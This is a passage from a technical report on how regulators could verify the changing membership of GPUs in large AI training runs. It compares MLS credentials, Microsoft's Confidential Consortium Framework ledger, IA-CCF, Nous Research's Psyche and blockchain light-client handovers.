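Beurdouche and colleagues list 13 academic analyses of MLS or its components, including two from 2025. Most cover drafts or individual parts of the protocol. The analyses are good evidence for the guarantees MLS makes to its members, but much weaker evidence for a regulator who receives copies of the messages from the operator.

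### Putting attestation in credentials

Each leaf contains a credential, which links a device's identity to its signature key. RFC 9420 defines two types, a bare identity and a chain of certificates. A valid certificate shows that the issuer vouched for the key, but not that the device runs approved firmware, since a server with altered firmware could present the same certificate. If the operator runs the authentication service, it could also issue credentials to servers that don't exist.

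Several recent drafts come close to filling this gap:

- Mahy (2026), in *Messaging Layer Security Credentials using Selective Disclosure JSON and CBOR Web Tokens*, proposes credentials that carry signed claims tied to a device's key. The draft doesn't mention attestation, but an issuer that had checked a server's firmware could presumably add the result as a claim.
- Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz (2025), in *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity*, describe programs that get credentials only after their environment passes attestation. An MLS authentication service could work the same way.
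- Tschofenig and Mihalcea (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, put attestation evidence in the message that carries a certificate. Their method is for connections between two parties, whereas an MLS group may have thousands.

None of the three defines an MLS credential that contains attestation evidence. Such a credential would have to tie the evidence to the MLS signature key, as C8s does for its pods' keys. Otherwise, an operator could pair one server's genuine report with another server's key. IETF's *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* addresses this attack by binding the private key to the attested state of the device.

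Evidence also goes out of date. MLS members can replace their credentials during a run, but frequent renewals would be awkward in a large group. If each of 12,250 servers renewed once a day with its own commit, a new MLS epoch would begin about every 7 seconds. Combining many renewals in one commit would reduce the number of epochs but leave blank nodes above every renewed leaf, as removals do. It may be simpler to require fresh evidence when a server joins and collect later reports separately. Each report would include the server's signature key and the current transcript hash, so a verifier could match it to the right member and epoch.

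## Confidential Consortium Framework: node changes recorded in a signed ledger

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software from Microsoft, guards against forks like those a dishonest delivery service can cause in MLS. A small group of servers agrees on one ordered ledger, which records every change in the group's membership. Microsoft uses CCF in production as the basis of Azure Confidential Ledger, a service for tamper-evident records. CCF combines attestation, changing membership and outside checks in one system, although usually for only a handful of servers.

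Each server, called a node, holds a copy of the ledger. Operators run the nodes, a consortium of members governs the service, and users send it requests. Howard, Alder and colleagues assume in *Confidential Consortium Framework* (2023) that operators may be dishonest, so CCF runs inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a machine that its owner can't read or alter. An outsider still has to trust the hardware, its manufacturer and the code. The design also doesn't prevent an operator from shutting down the service.

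### One node from arrival to retirement

In a test with three nodes and three members, Howard and colleagues killed node 0 and replaced it with node 3. A new node generates a key pair in protected memory, and the node's ID is the SHA-256 hash of the public key, as Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains. The processor signs evidence containing this hash and a measurement of the node's code, which ties the evidence to the key, as in C8s. Microsoft says the node may join only if the evidence is valid and the measurement is on a list that the members control. On AMD processors, the evidence also includes the hash of a policy that limits what the node's software container may do. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* describes how members approve these policies.

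Five ledger entries record the main steps of the replacement:

| Entry number | Content |
|---|---|
| 198,408 | Node 3 is pending |
| 207,341 | Member 0 proposes to trust node 3 and remove node 0 |
| 208,098 | Member 0 votes in favor |
| 209,096 | Member 1 votes in favor, the proposal passes, node 3 becomes trusted and node 0 starts retiring |
| 210,844 | Node 0 is retired |

The numbers are far apart because a user kept writing to the ledger during the test. Microsoft's *Built-in Maps* lists what the ledger stores about each node, including its public key, its status and the full signed evidence. The ledger also keeps the members' signed requests, so an auditor can check who proposed a change and who voted for it. (In Microsoft's current documentation, "retired" is the status after the first step of removal, and a separate marker records the second.)

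The voting rules are in a program called the constitution. By default, a proposal passes when more than half of the members vote for it. A consortium could instead give some members a veto, or let one member who is also an operator add and remove nodes alone. An outsider needs to read the constitution as well as the votes, because an accepted proposal could have been approved by three governments or by the operator alone.

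### Agreement between the old and new nodes

One node, the primary, adds entries to the ledger and sends them to the others. An ordinary entry needs copies on a majority of nodes. An entry that changes the set of nodes needs copies on a majority of the old set and a majority of the new one, according to Microsoft's *Consensus Protocol*.

In the test, nodes 1 and 2 form a majority of both the three old nodes and the three new ones, so they can complete the change without waiting for node 3 to catch up. If a service moved from nodes A, B and C to nodes D, E and F, at least two nodes from each group would have to acknowledge the entry. Unlike in torchft, the two groups don't need a node in common, because a majority of the old group has to take part in the handover. This also prevents a second, conflicting handover, since any other majority of A, B and C would include at least one node that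 had already acknowledged the first.

A healthy node can't leave as soon as this entry commits. If A, B and C switched off immediately and D became primary before receiving notice that the change was complete, D would wait for a majority of the old group and the service would be stuck. Retiring nodes therefore stay available until a second entry confirms that all future primaries will have that notice.

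A node that crashes can't resume under its old identity. Its owner might have replaced the ledger on its disk with an earlier copy, so the node generates a new key and rejoins as a new member. This is the rule suggested earlier for repaired GPU servers. A CCF node ID identifies one launch of the software, not a particular chip, so a verifier counting chips would need an identifier that survives a restart.

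Retiring a node also leaves a security problem that MLS would handle better. All trusted nodes share the service's private key, which is used to sign the certificates of individual nodes. After a node leaves, members can change the key that encrypts the ledger, but the service's private key stays the same until a disaster recovery. Someone who kept a retired node running and broke its hardware protection could use the service key to certify false nodes.

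### Signed roots and receipts

CCF hashes every entry into a Merkle tree that covers the whole ledger. The primary signs the root at intervals and adds the signature to the ledger as another entry. Earlier entries count as committed only after such a signature has committed. In one test with a signature after every 100 transactions, Howard and colleagues found that most writes took 1.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, while a write that triggered a signature took 2.3 milliseconds.

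An auditor with the full ledger can rebuild the Merkle tree and compare it with every signed root, using the node keys recorded in the ledger. Microsoft's *Merkle Tree* describes this procedure. CCF keeps entries about nodes and votes unencrypted, so the auditor can read them without the keys to users' data.

Someone who wants to check a single entry can ask for a receipt. It contains the sibling hashes that connect the entry to a root, the signature on that root, and the certificate of the node that signed it. For a ledger with 210,844 entries, the path has at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. The entry's own leaf in the tree is

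$$\text{leaf} = H\big(\text{write digest} \,\|\, H(\text{commit evidence}) \,\|\, \text{claims digest}\big).$$

The write digest is a hash of the changes the entry made. The claims digest is a hash of any other data the application makes provable, such as a document a user submitted. The commit evidence is a value that only the service's nodes can calculate, and they release it only after the entry commits. Without it, an operator could take an entry that the primary wrote to disk and later discarded, and present it as a permanent part of the ledger.

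### Checking one admission offline

Suppose a regulator wants to check, months later and without contacting the service, that the consortium properly admitted node 3. The regulator needs the service's certificate from a source it trusts, the members' certificates, and the relevant ledger entries with their receipts. The first four steps of the check follow Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions*, and the rest use the ledger's data on nodes and votes.

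1. Hash the changes in entry 209,096, which made node 3 trusted, and compare the result with the write digest in the receipt.
2. Calculate the leaf from the formula above and combine it with the sibling hashes to get the root.
3. Check the signature on the root with the signing node's certificate.
4. Check that the service's certificate vouches for the signing node. Anyone can produce a valid receipt for a service they have made up, so this step is worthless unless the regulator already knows the right certificate.
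5. Repeat these steps for entry 198,408, which contains node 3's public key and evidence. Hash the key and confirm that the result is the node's ID.
6. Check the manufacturer's signature on the evidence. Confirm that the evidence contains the same hash of the key and that its code measurement was on the approved list at that time.
7. Check the members' signatures on the proposal and ballots, and compare the votes with the constitution then in force.

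If everything matches, the regulator has strong evidence that node 3 ran approved code when it joined and that enough members voted for it. The receipts don't rule out that the members removed node 3 a minute later, or removed its code from the approved list just before the vote. To rule these out, the regulator also needs the other governance entries, or one of the methods blockchains use to check without the full history.

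Microsoft's documentation includes reference code for these checks, but a treaty partner might prefer software from someone else. A common format would make that easier, and *COSE Receipts with CCF* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2025) proposes one as an internet standard.

### A new identity after a disaster

If too many nodes fail for the rest to form a majority, the service stops. Operators can then start a new service from a surviving copy of the ledger. When they have several copies, they can use the one with the highest signed entry number. Howard and colleagues call this a best-effort recovery, because the surviving copy may lack some committed entries.

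The recovered service has a new private key and certificate. Before the service opens, the members vote on a proposal that names both the old certificate and the new one, so the ledger shows where the identity changed. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares*, this also helps prevent forks. Members then submit their shares of a recovery key to unlock users' encrypted data. An outsider can read the entries about nodes without these shares.

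After a recovery, receipts also include certificates in which the new identity endorses the earlier ones. These help a regulator that knows the new certificate and wants to check old receipts. They are less useful to a regulator that knows only the old certificate, since anyone could create a new identity and use it to endorse the old one. That regulator could instead check the members' signed votes if it already had the members' certificates.

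A recovery could also erase a membership change. If the best surviving copy ended at entry 209,000, the recovered ledger would contain the proposal to admit node 3 but not the admission. A regulator who collected the receipt for entry 209,096 could still prove that the admission happened. An operator might cause such a loss deliberately by destroying the newer copies, so outsiders should collect receipts regularly instead of waiting for an audit. The ledger nodes should also be in different buildings, or one power failure could stop both the training run and the ledger.

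### Bugs in how CCF changes its nodes

All of this assumes that CCF's code is correct. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) tested part of that assumption in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*. They wrote a formal model of how the nodes agree, used software to explore about 100 million of its possible states, and compared the model with logs from the real code. They found six serious bugs and fixed them before any affected users.

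Two of the bugs involved node changes. The first was in electing a new primary. During a change, a candidate should need a majority of the old group and a majority of the new one, but CCF required only a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose a service was moving from A, B and C to C, D, E, F and G. The combined group has seven nodes, so D could win with four votes, from D, E, F and G. If A and B had not yet received the change, A could win at the same time with two of the old group's three votes, its own and B's. The service would then have two primaries and possibly two versions of the ledger.

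Finding this bug took 48 hours of checking on a 128-core machine. The bug had done no harm in production because operators had added and removed nodes one at a time, and after such a small change any two winning majorities still share a node. Moving the whole ledger to another data center in one step might have triggered the bug.

The second bug let a retiring node stop responding before all future primaries had been notified that it had left. The rest of the service could then wait for it forever, which would have stopped new changes from being recorded but would not have falsified the ledger.

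The other four bugs could have made nodes disagree about committed entries. The first fix for one bug passed all the tests but caused a new error, which the formal model revealed months later. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues now run their checks as part of CCF's regular development. The checks make the agreement protocol much more trustworthy, though they can't explore every possible sequence of events.

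They also don't cover the code that checks attestation evidence. The first finding listed in IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) is an incorrect check of AMD attestation reports in CCF, marked as fixed. Such a bug could let in a node that should have failed. Because the ledger stores the original evidence and not just a note that the node passed, an auditor can run a corrected check on nodes that joined years earlier. A record of GPU membership should keep the original evidence for the same reason.

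### Blaming particular members with IA-CCF

CCF's guarantees also depend on the trusted hardware. If someone breaks it, a node can sign anything. *IA-CCF* (Shamis, Pietzuch and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that can still identify dishonest nodes and the members responsible for them. Each member signs the public keys of the nodes it runs, so a node's signature can be traced to a member.

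Suppose members A, B, C and D each run one node, and a receipt needs signatures from three of the four. A regulator holds a receipt, signed by A, B and C, which states that entry 500 removed a server. A treaty partner holds a receipt, signed by B, C and D, which gives different content for entry 500. B and C signed both, so at least those two misbehaved. In general, with $N = 3f + 1$ nodes and receipts signed by $N - f$ of them, two contradictory receipts share at least

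$$2(N - f) - N = f + 1$$

signers. This works even if all four members colluded and rewrote the ledger, because they can't take back receipts that outsiders already hold. As with any fork, though, the regulator and the treaty partner have to compare what they hold.

If the two receipts come from before and after a change of primary, the auditor also examines the signed messages that the nodes exchanged during the change. If the nodes agreed on a false result, the auditor reruns the transactions from the last saved state. If the nodes refuse to hand over the ledger, an outside enforcer, such as a court, demands it from the members and punishes those who miss a deadline. Shamis and colleagues acknowledge that this could punish an honest but slow member, so they suggest generous deadlines.

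To check an old receipt, an auditor must also know which nodes existed at the time. Every receipt gives the position of the latest governance change (a change to the members, the nodes or the service's code). The auditor follows these changes back to the first entry, whose hash serves as the service's name, and collects a receipt for each change. Before a new set of nodes takes over, the outgoing nodes sign a closing record that commits them to the vote behind the change. If they sign two different closing records for the same set of nodes, the auditor can blame everyone who signed both, including members who have since left.

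This accountability adds little overhead. On four machines, the prototype handled 47,841 transactions a second with receipts and 51,209 without, a loss of about 7%. The paper gives 3%, which doesn't match its own figures. A receipt is 623 bytes with four nodes and 1,565 bytes with ten, and its signatures take 18 and 52 milliseconds to check, respectively. Even if a four-node service changed its nodes 160 times a day for 90 days, its 14,400 receipts would total about 9 megabytes, and an auditor could check their signatures in just over four minutes.

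The method catches nodes that contradict themselves or calculate incorrectly, but not a user who submits a false statement that the nodes record correctly. For example, if an operator reported a working GPU server as dead, every node could correctly record and sign the report.

### Using such a ledger for a training cluster

A training cluster could hardly make every GPU server a voting node. With Meta's 12,288 servers, each entry would need acknowledgments from at least 6,145 of them. In IA-CCF, throughput fell as the number of nodes grew, and the prototype's message format allowed at most 64. A more practical design would have about five ledger nodes and treat the GPUs as data. Nobody appears to have built this, but CCF lets developers write their own application code, which could work like this:

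1. When a spare server joins, it sends the ledger nodes its GPUs' attestation reports, made with a nonce from the ledger nodes.
2. The application code checks the reports and the registered pool, and confirms that the GPUs don't already belong to another run.
3. It writes the new membership view to the ledger and gives the server a receipt.

The members would vote on changes to the pool, the code and the ledger nodes, but not on each of the roughly 80 daily replacements. The code could instead apply the same rule to every replacement, and outsiders could use the ledger nodes' attestation to confirm which code was running.

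Speed should not be a problem. If each of Meta's 98,304 GPUs submitted a statement at every 20-second step, the ledger would receive about 4,900 statements a second. In tests by Howard, Alder and colleagues, a five-node CCF service handled 64,800 writes a second. Those writes were only 20 characters long, and checking signatures would slow the service down, but recording only membership changes would be a trivial load. The tests used Intel's SGX hardware, whereas Microsoft now lists AMD's SEV-SNP, so current speeds may differ.

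Who runs the ledger nodes matters more. If the training company ran all five, it could stop the ledger whenever a record became inconvenient. If it ran only two, with a regulator running two and a treaty partner running one, no party could complete an entry alone, and the company could not halt the ledger by switching off its own nodes.

Even then, the GPU list would be weaker evidence than CCF's list of its own nodes. A machine missing from the node list can't do a node's job, because it doesn't get the service's keys and can't vote. But a GPU can train without anything from the ledger, so the ledger would have no record of chips that the operator never reported.

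The ledger would still make it harder for the operator to change its account later. In the noon example, the operator would have to report the server dead before recording its replacement. If an inspector found the server running elsewhere that evening, the operator couldn't insert an earlier entry that recorded a move to another job. The ledger gives the order of events but not a trustworthy time for each. A regulator who received each signed root promptly could still work out roughly when the operator made each report.

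To make reporting necessary, the ledger would have to control something that GPUs need, such as FlexHEG's session keys. A guarantee processor could withhold its key from a new GPU until it received a ledger receipt for that GPU's admission. This would keep unreported GPUs out of the declared run, but it wouldn't prevent their use in a separate one.

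## Public blockchains: Psyche's training membership and light-client checks

A ledger like CCF's needs a consortium that can agree on who runs its nodes. A public blockchain avoids that negotiation because its validators, the machines that maintain the ledger, belong to many different owners, and anyone can read the ledger. If an operator recorded its membership changes there, a regulator wouldn't have to ask the operator for a copy.

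Psyche, a training network built by the AI company Nous Research, already does something like this. It trains models on machines spread across the internet and keeps its list of participants on the Solana blockchain.

### How a Psyche run admits and drops nodes

A smart contract, a program that the blockchain's validators run, acts as the coordinator of each training run. According to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, the coordinator records the participants and information about the run, moves it from one phase to the next, and supplies the random numbers that determine which node trains on which data. The nodes send compressed training results directly to one another, outside the blockchain.

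Nous Research divides a run into epochs of, for example, 500 training steps, which is yet another use of the word. A Psyche epoch goes through these phases:

1. **Waiting.** The coordinator waits until a minimum number of nodes has connected.
2. **Warmup.** The nodes download the model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or in pieces from one another. If too many disconnect, the run goes back to waiting.
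3. **Training.** Each node fetches its share of the data, trains on it and sends out its result.
4. **Witnessing.** Nodes that the coordinator has chosen at random report whose results arrived. The run then returns to phase 3 for the next step.
5. **Cooldown.** When the epoch ends, some nodes save a checkpoint, and the run goes back to waiting. The same happens early if too few nodes remain or too few witnesses report.

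LambdaClass, a company that helps develop Psyche, explains in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that nodes can join or leave in an orderly way only between epochs. But nodes also crash. When a node receives nothing from another, it reports this to the coordinator, which removes the silent node after enough reports. The run later repeats the training on the removed node's data.

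The list of participants can therefore shrink during an epoch but not grow. If 24 nodes start an epoch, and one crashes at step 120 and another at step 300, that Psyche epoch has three membership views.

In the noon example, only the operator signed the statement that the server had left. In Psyche, several other nodes have to report that a node has stopped responding, and they may belong to different owners. That is better evidence of a departure, although enough colluding nodes could remove a healthy one.

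### What the witnesses report

A witness summarizes the results it has received in a Bloom filter, a compact way to record a set. The filter starts as a row of zeros. For each item, the witness calculates several hash functions, each of which points to a position in the row, and changes those positions to 1. To test later whether an item is in the set, anyone can calculate the same positions. If any of them is still 0, the item is definitely absent. If all are 1, it is probably present, but other items may have set those positions by coincidence. With $m$ bits, $n$ items and $k$ hash functions, the chance of such a false match is about

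$$\left(1 - e^{-kn/m}\right)^k.$$

A Bloom filter with 1,000 bits and seven hash functions, holding 100 results, has about a 0.8% chance of a false match. It takes up 125 bytes, while a list of 100 hashes would take 3,200. Nous Research chose Bloom filters over a Merkle tree for efficiency and accepts the occasional false match. A Merkle tree would be better for a membership record that people might dispute years later, because a false match could credit an absent node with a result.

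A witness report shows that a result arrived, but not that the node calculated it correctly. To check the calculation, Nous Research plans to have some nodes repeat others' work, but it describes finding a practical way to do this as an open problem. Honest results can differ because of rounding and because each node has a slightly different copy of the model, so the check has to measure whether two results are similar enough. The company is testing a combination of three measures: how much the two results overlap, how far apart their values are in total, and how many positions differ. A strict threshold would reject honest nodes, while a loose one would let an attacker push the model slightly in a chosen direction at every step.

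### Psyche's runs so far

In April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a successful test run with a 15-billion-parameter model. The next run, Consilience, trained a 40-billion-parameter model, with a planned 20 trillion tokens of data. In a later announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to then and said that the company was moving on to other models. The announcement doesn't give the number of tokens the run had processed. The Psyche Foundation has published Consilience checkpoints and several 4-billion-parameter models, whose names suggest that they were trained to compare different mixes of training data.

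The best-documented run produced Hermes 4.3, a model with 36 billion parameters. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company further trained an existing ByteDance model on 24 Psyche nodes, which together processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. The company also trained a version conventionally for comparison, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. *Use Case*, an undated case study from iroh, which supplies Psyche's networking software, gives a typical size of 30 to 50 nodes, spread over several cloud providers and privately owned machines.

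Nous Research still listed Psyche among its products in 2026, which is only weak evidence that large runs are continuing. The runs Nous has described are far smaller than Meta's, so nobody has shown that a public blockchain can serve a cluster as large as Meta's. However, 160 membership changes a day would not be many transactions.

### An account is not a chip

Anyone can look up Psyche's transactions on public websites that display Solana's ledger. The transactions show which accounts joined a run, when they joined, and what the witnesses reported. This record is stronger evidence than torchft's list, where a replica's name is just text, because each account's owner signed the request to join. The operator also can't quietly rewrite an entry later, since many other parties hold copies of the ledger.

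However, participants generate their own keys, and the design that Nous Research describes doesn't tie those keys to a manufacturer's certificate, so the record doesn't identify the hardware behind an account. One owner could open several accounts, or move an account to another server without changing the record.

Even the number of chips is uncertain. The company split each copy of Hermes 4.3 among several GPUs, so 24 nodes could mean 192 GPUs if each node was a server of eight. An outsider could calculate a lower limit from the speed of the run. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the nodes together performed

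$$6 \times 36 \times 10^{9} \times 144{,}000 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{16}\ \text{operations per second}.$$

That would take at least 31 H100s running at their theoretical maximum, and in practice perhaps two or three times as many. The calculation assumes the reported speed is correct, and it can't reveal GPUs that were doing something else.

*Agora* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in another network for training over the internet. After admitting a node, the operator cannot connect to it and confirm that it is doing the work. A monitoring program accepts progress reports only if they are signed by a node entitled to make them, and flags forgeries. The signature establishes who made a report but not whether the report is true.

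When a node joins, its blockchain entry could include its GPU's attestation report or a hash of the report. The chip would then be backed by a manufacturer's certificate. Psyche would be less appealing to people with older gaming GPUs, which can't produce such reports, but a company with a data center full of recent NVIDIA hardware would not have that problem.

### Sync committees on Ethereum

Most people who look up a blockchain transaction rely on someone else's website, which could show them a false ledger. They could instead download the ledger and replay every transaction, but that takes a powerful machine. A light client is a program that avoids both by checking the validators' signatures on short block headers. It needs to know whose signatures to accept even as the validators change, and a regulator has the same difficulty.

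Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, handles this with sync committees. The protocol draws 512 validators at random, favoring those with larger deposits, to sign headers for light clients. They serve for 256 of Ethereum's own epochs of 6.4 minutes each, or about 27 hours. A light client follows them like this:

1. It starts with the hash of a recent block from a source it trusts. It downloads the 512 public keys of the current committee, with a Merkle proof that they belong to that block's state.
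2. Every 12 seconds, the committee members sign the latest header. The network combines their signatures into one of 96 bytes and adds 512 bits that show who signed.
3. Each header commits to the keys of the next committee as well. The client downloads those keys and checks them against a header that at least two thirds of the current committee, or 342 members, have signed.
4. When the 27 hours are over, the client switches to the next committee and repeats step 3.

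Each committee certifies its successor. A client that has been offline for a year needs about 320 handovers to catch up. Each committee's keys are about 25 kilobytes, so the total is roughly 8 megabytes. The client needs no data about the other validators.

The random draw makes such a small sample safe, because an attacker with half of all deposits would have less than one chance in a trillion of getting 342 seats in a given period. Ethereum confiscates part of a validator's deposit for certain contradictory votes on blocks, but it has no such penalty for sync committee members who sign a false header. A light client therefore depends more on most members being honest than on their fear of losing money.

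A training cluster could copy Ethereum's committee handover. A random 512 of the 98,304 GPUs could sign each epoch record, which would include the keys of the next 512. This would require fewer signatures than having every GPU sign, but it wouldn't make a conspiracy less likely because, unlike Ethereum's validators, the GPUs all have the same owner.

### Skipping ahead when membership changes

CometBFT, formerly called Tendermint, is software that many smaller blockchains use to agree on blocks. It has no special committee. All validators sign every block, with votes in proportion to their deposits, and the header names the validators for the next block by a hash. A light client could follow every change in turn, but usually it can jump from an old block that it trusts to a much later one, as long as:

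- validators with more than a third of the votes in the old set signed the new block, and
- validators with more than two thirds of the votes in the new set signed it.

The first condition depends on dishonest validators holding less than a third of the old votes. If validators with more than a third of those votes signed, at least one of them must be honest.

Suppose there are always nine validators with one vote each. A client trusts block 100 and wants to check block 400. More than a third of nine means at least four, and more than two thirds means at least seven.

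| Block | Validators | Who signed | Signers from block 100's set | Signers from block 250's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A to I | Already trusted | | |
| 250 | D to L | D, E, F, G, J, K, L | 4 (D, E, F, G) | |
| 400 | G to O | G, H, I, J, K, L, M | 3 (G, H, I) | 6 (G to L) |

The client can't jump directly to block 400 because only three of the validators it already trusts signed that block. It therefore tries block 250, which is halfway. Four of the validators it trusts signed block 250, as did seven of that block's own nine validators, so the client accepts it. The client now trusts block 250's validators too, and six of them signed block 400, so it can jump from block 250 to block 400. If block 250 had also failed, the client would have tried block 175.

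CCF requires majorities of both groups before a change takes effect, and torchft needs at least one surviving replica. CometBFT's rule is for someone who arrives later and wants to skip the steps in between, as an auditor would. In a cluster with 12,288 servers and 80 permanent replacements a day, about 56% of the original servers would remain after 90 days. If every current server signed the latest epoch record, an auditor who knew only the first list could check that record in a single jump. If barely two thirds signed, newcomers might make up so many of the signers that the auditor could rely on a single jump only for about the first 62 days, and might need an intermediate record after that.

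The jump would confirm the final list but not the changes that led to it. An auditor who wanted to know when a particular server left would still need the records in between.

The second condition also gives less protection than it seems to, because a forger can invent a new set of validators and sign for all of them. Only the signatures from the old set are hard to get. In the example, any four of validators A to I could get the client to accept a false block 250. In the training cluster, it would take 4,097 servers. One company owns them all, so that number would matter only if protected hardware held the keys and the company had to break into each server separately.

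### Former members who keep their keys

Validators can leave and take back their deposits, but they still have their old signing keys. By block 400, A to F have all left. Four of them could now sign a false block 250 and show it to a client that last checked the chain at block 100. The client would accept it. This is a long-range attack, and the signers no longer have deposits to lose. The attacker might also be someone who bought their old keys.

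The signatures themselves can't settle which history is real, because the same keys could have made both. Blockchain developers have three main replies.

A CometBFT client trusts an old set of validators only for a fixed time. Many of these blockchains hold a departing validator's deposit for 21 days, and a client might set its limit at 14. Anyone who signed a false block within that time could still lose a deposit if someone reports the forgery soon enough. A client that has been offline longer than its limit must restart from a newer block. The method also needs a reasonably accurate clock.

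A light client can start from a trusted checkpoint, a recent block hash obtained outside the chain from a source such as a software release or several independent websites. It then rejects any history that conflicts with that hash. Ethereum's light clients always start this way. The client has to trust the source, but it can compare several, and one correct hash rules out every false history up to that block.

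**Key deletion.** Validators sign with short-lived keys and delete each one afterward, so a former member has no keys left to sign with. Two other blockchains, Algorand and Cardano, use versions of this. But nobody can see whether a validator deleted a key, and a validator who expects to sell it later has a reason to keep it. *Training Witnesses* (2026), which proposes a way to verify a training run without trusting the trainer, includes a component for "record signature ratcheting". In cryptography, ratcheting usually means replacing a key with a successor from which nobody can recover the old one.

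### GPUs that leave with their signing keys

A GPU that leaves a cluster is like a former validator that never had a deposit. If all 80 daily failures led to permanent replacements, 57,600 GPUs would leave the cluster over a 90-day run. Many would be broken, but ByteRobust's evictions suggest that many others would still work and go to another job or a secondhand buyer. An NVIDIA GPU keeps its built-in secret after it leaves, so for as long as it works, it can sign statements that can be traced to the same chip.

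Suppose the server in the noon example wasn't dead and spent the following week on an undeclared run. When an inspector asks months later where it was, the operator could have its eight GPUs sign statements that place them in a declared run that week. The regulator's nonces from that week wouldn't expose the lie if the operator had saved them, because a nonce proves only that a signature was made after the nonce was issued, not how long after. To rule out backdating, someone other than the operator has to receive the statements, or at least their hashes, during that week.

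This makes checkpoints the easiest of the three replies to adopt. The operator could send the regulator a hash of each epoch record as soon as the record was complete. At 160 records a day, the hashes would total about 5 kilobytes. The regulator would then reject any history that didn't match the hashes, no matter how many former members had signed it. A treaty partner that joined a year later could ask several governments for the latest hash and compare their answers. The operator could also publish the hashes on a public blockchain, which would give them an approximate date and let everyone see the same ones.

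Trust periods would be more expensive to copy. They work because a departing validator leaves a deposit behind. The closest equivalent would be to keep departing GPUs under seal until outsiders had checked the records. At the same failure rate, holding them for 14 days would tie up 8,960 GPUs, or about 9% of the cluster. An operator would lose little by setting aside broken GPUs, but it would object to locking away healthy ones.

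Key deletion would require a second key in addition to the permanent one, and no GPU maker appears to offer it for this purpose. One possible version uses a new key each day:

1. Each GPU generates a key pair in protected memory and signs the public key with its permanent key.
2. The operator puts all the public keys in a Merkle tree and sends the regulator the root before the day begins.
3. The GPUs sign that day's membership statements only with the new keys.
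4. At the end of the day, or when a GPU leaves the run, its firmware erases the private key.

Without the second step, a GPU that had left could generate a fresh key months later, sign it with its permanent key and claim that the fresh key dated from an earlier day. With 32-byte keys, the full lists for 98,304 GPUs would take about 283 megabytes over 90 days. A server that lost power suddenly couldn't carry out the fourth step, but a key held only in working memory would disappear anyway, as in C8s. The regulator would still have to trust the firmware to erase keys, and would need attestation to know that the GPU was running that firmware.

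## The cases compared, and an epoch record for a training cluster

None of the systems described so far certifies a training cluster's changing membership from start to finish, but most handle part of the problem. Of the entries in the table, fixed sets, boundary recording and FlexHEG are proposals that nobody has built, and the swarm protocols are mostly research prototypes.

| Case | What it certifies | Who signs | Who fixes the order of changes | A departed member's keys | What an outsider can check |
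|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | Which chips may connect at high speed | The approving authority | The authority, by version number | Removed chips can keep working together under the old list | An upper limit on the pod's size |
| Boundary recording | Data entering or leaving a site | Nobody; the verifier receives hashes directly | Verifier and operator each note arrival times | Members have no keys | Whether declared work matches the traffic |
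| torchft, ByteRobust, ElasWave | Nothing; they keep lists for the operator | Nobody | The operator's control software | Members have no keys | Nothing without trusting the operator |
| NVIDIA's GPU attestation | One GPU's identity, firmware and driver | The GPU | Nobody; a nonce shows only freshness | The built-in key keeps working | That the chip is genuine and runs known firmware |
| C8s | That a machine runs approved software | The certificate service | Nobody keeps a history | Certificates stay valid until they expire | The current allow-list and list of pods |
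| Swarm protocols | The health of devices registered earlier | The devices, often with shared keys | Nobody; each round stands alone | Shared keys keep working | A count or list for one round |
| FlexHEG | Which chips may exchange data | The guarantee processors and a governance system | Not specified for changes during a run | Removed chips hold old session keys | The approved graph and an upper limit on computation |
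| MLS | A group's members in each epoch | The member who commits the change | The delivery service | The new group secret shuts them out | The signed list and its history, if members send changes unencrypted |
| CCF | The ledger's own nodes and the votes that admitted them | The primary node and the voting members | A majority of the nodes | Retired nodes still hold the service key | Each admission, offline, with the original evidence |
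| Psyche | Accounts in a run and the results that witnesses received | Account owners | Solana's validators | Owners keep them | A public history of accounts, not chips |
| Blockchain light clients | The current validators | Earlier validators | The validators | Old keys can sign a false history | The current set, without every step in between |

A regulator needs to know which chips took part and in what order the membership changed, and none of the cases compared provides both. CCF comes closest, but its history covers its own few nodes, not GPUs.

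### The case for and against each answer

A fixed set requires the least work from the regulator, so it suits export licenses and small inference pods. In a training cluster of 98,000 GPUs with 80 failures a day, the membership list would be wrong within about 18 minutes, and an authority that had to approve every repair could stop the run by responding slowly.

A registered pool would stay accurate much longer, because most failures don't end with a new chip. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted more than 63,000 GPU errors over about two and a half years on a university supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. The usual remedy for the serious errors was a reset or a reboot. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, cite a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for 1,056 GPUs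 at the center that runs this machine. At that rate, a cluster of 98,304 GPUs would need about 110 replacements in 90 days. The estimate is shaky because it rests on about five GPUs a year. It may also be too low for a cluster that trains around the clock, since Cui and colleagues found that the H100s were busy only 20% of the time on average. Even at ten times the rate, the pool would change by only about 12 chips a day.

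If only the pool is certified, an operator could use its idle chips for a second, undeclared run without making the certificate false. Cui and colleagues project that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to handle GPU failures, far more than the four standbys per 1,024 machines that ByteRobust keeps. For Meta's cluster, 5–20% would be roughly 5,000 to 20,000 GPUs.

The regulator in the noon example needs a sequence of views to learn which chips were training at one o'clock. The sequence would also help someone who wanted to repeat a training step, since the result depends on how many replicas contributed. But it records every departure as a statement by the operator. The lists also reveal how often the operator's hardware fails and how its cluster is arranged, which the operator may not want a rival government to learn.

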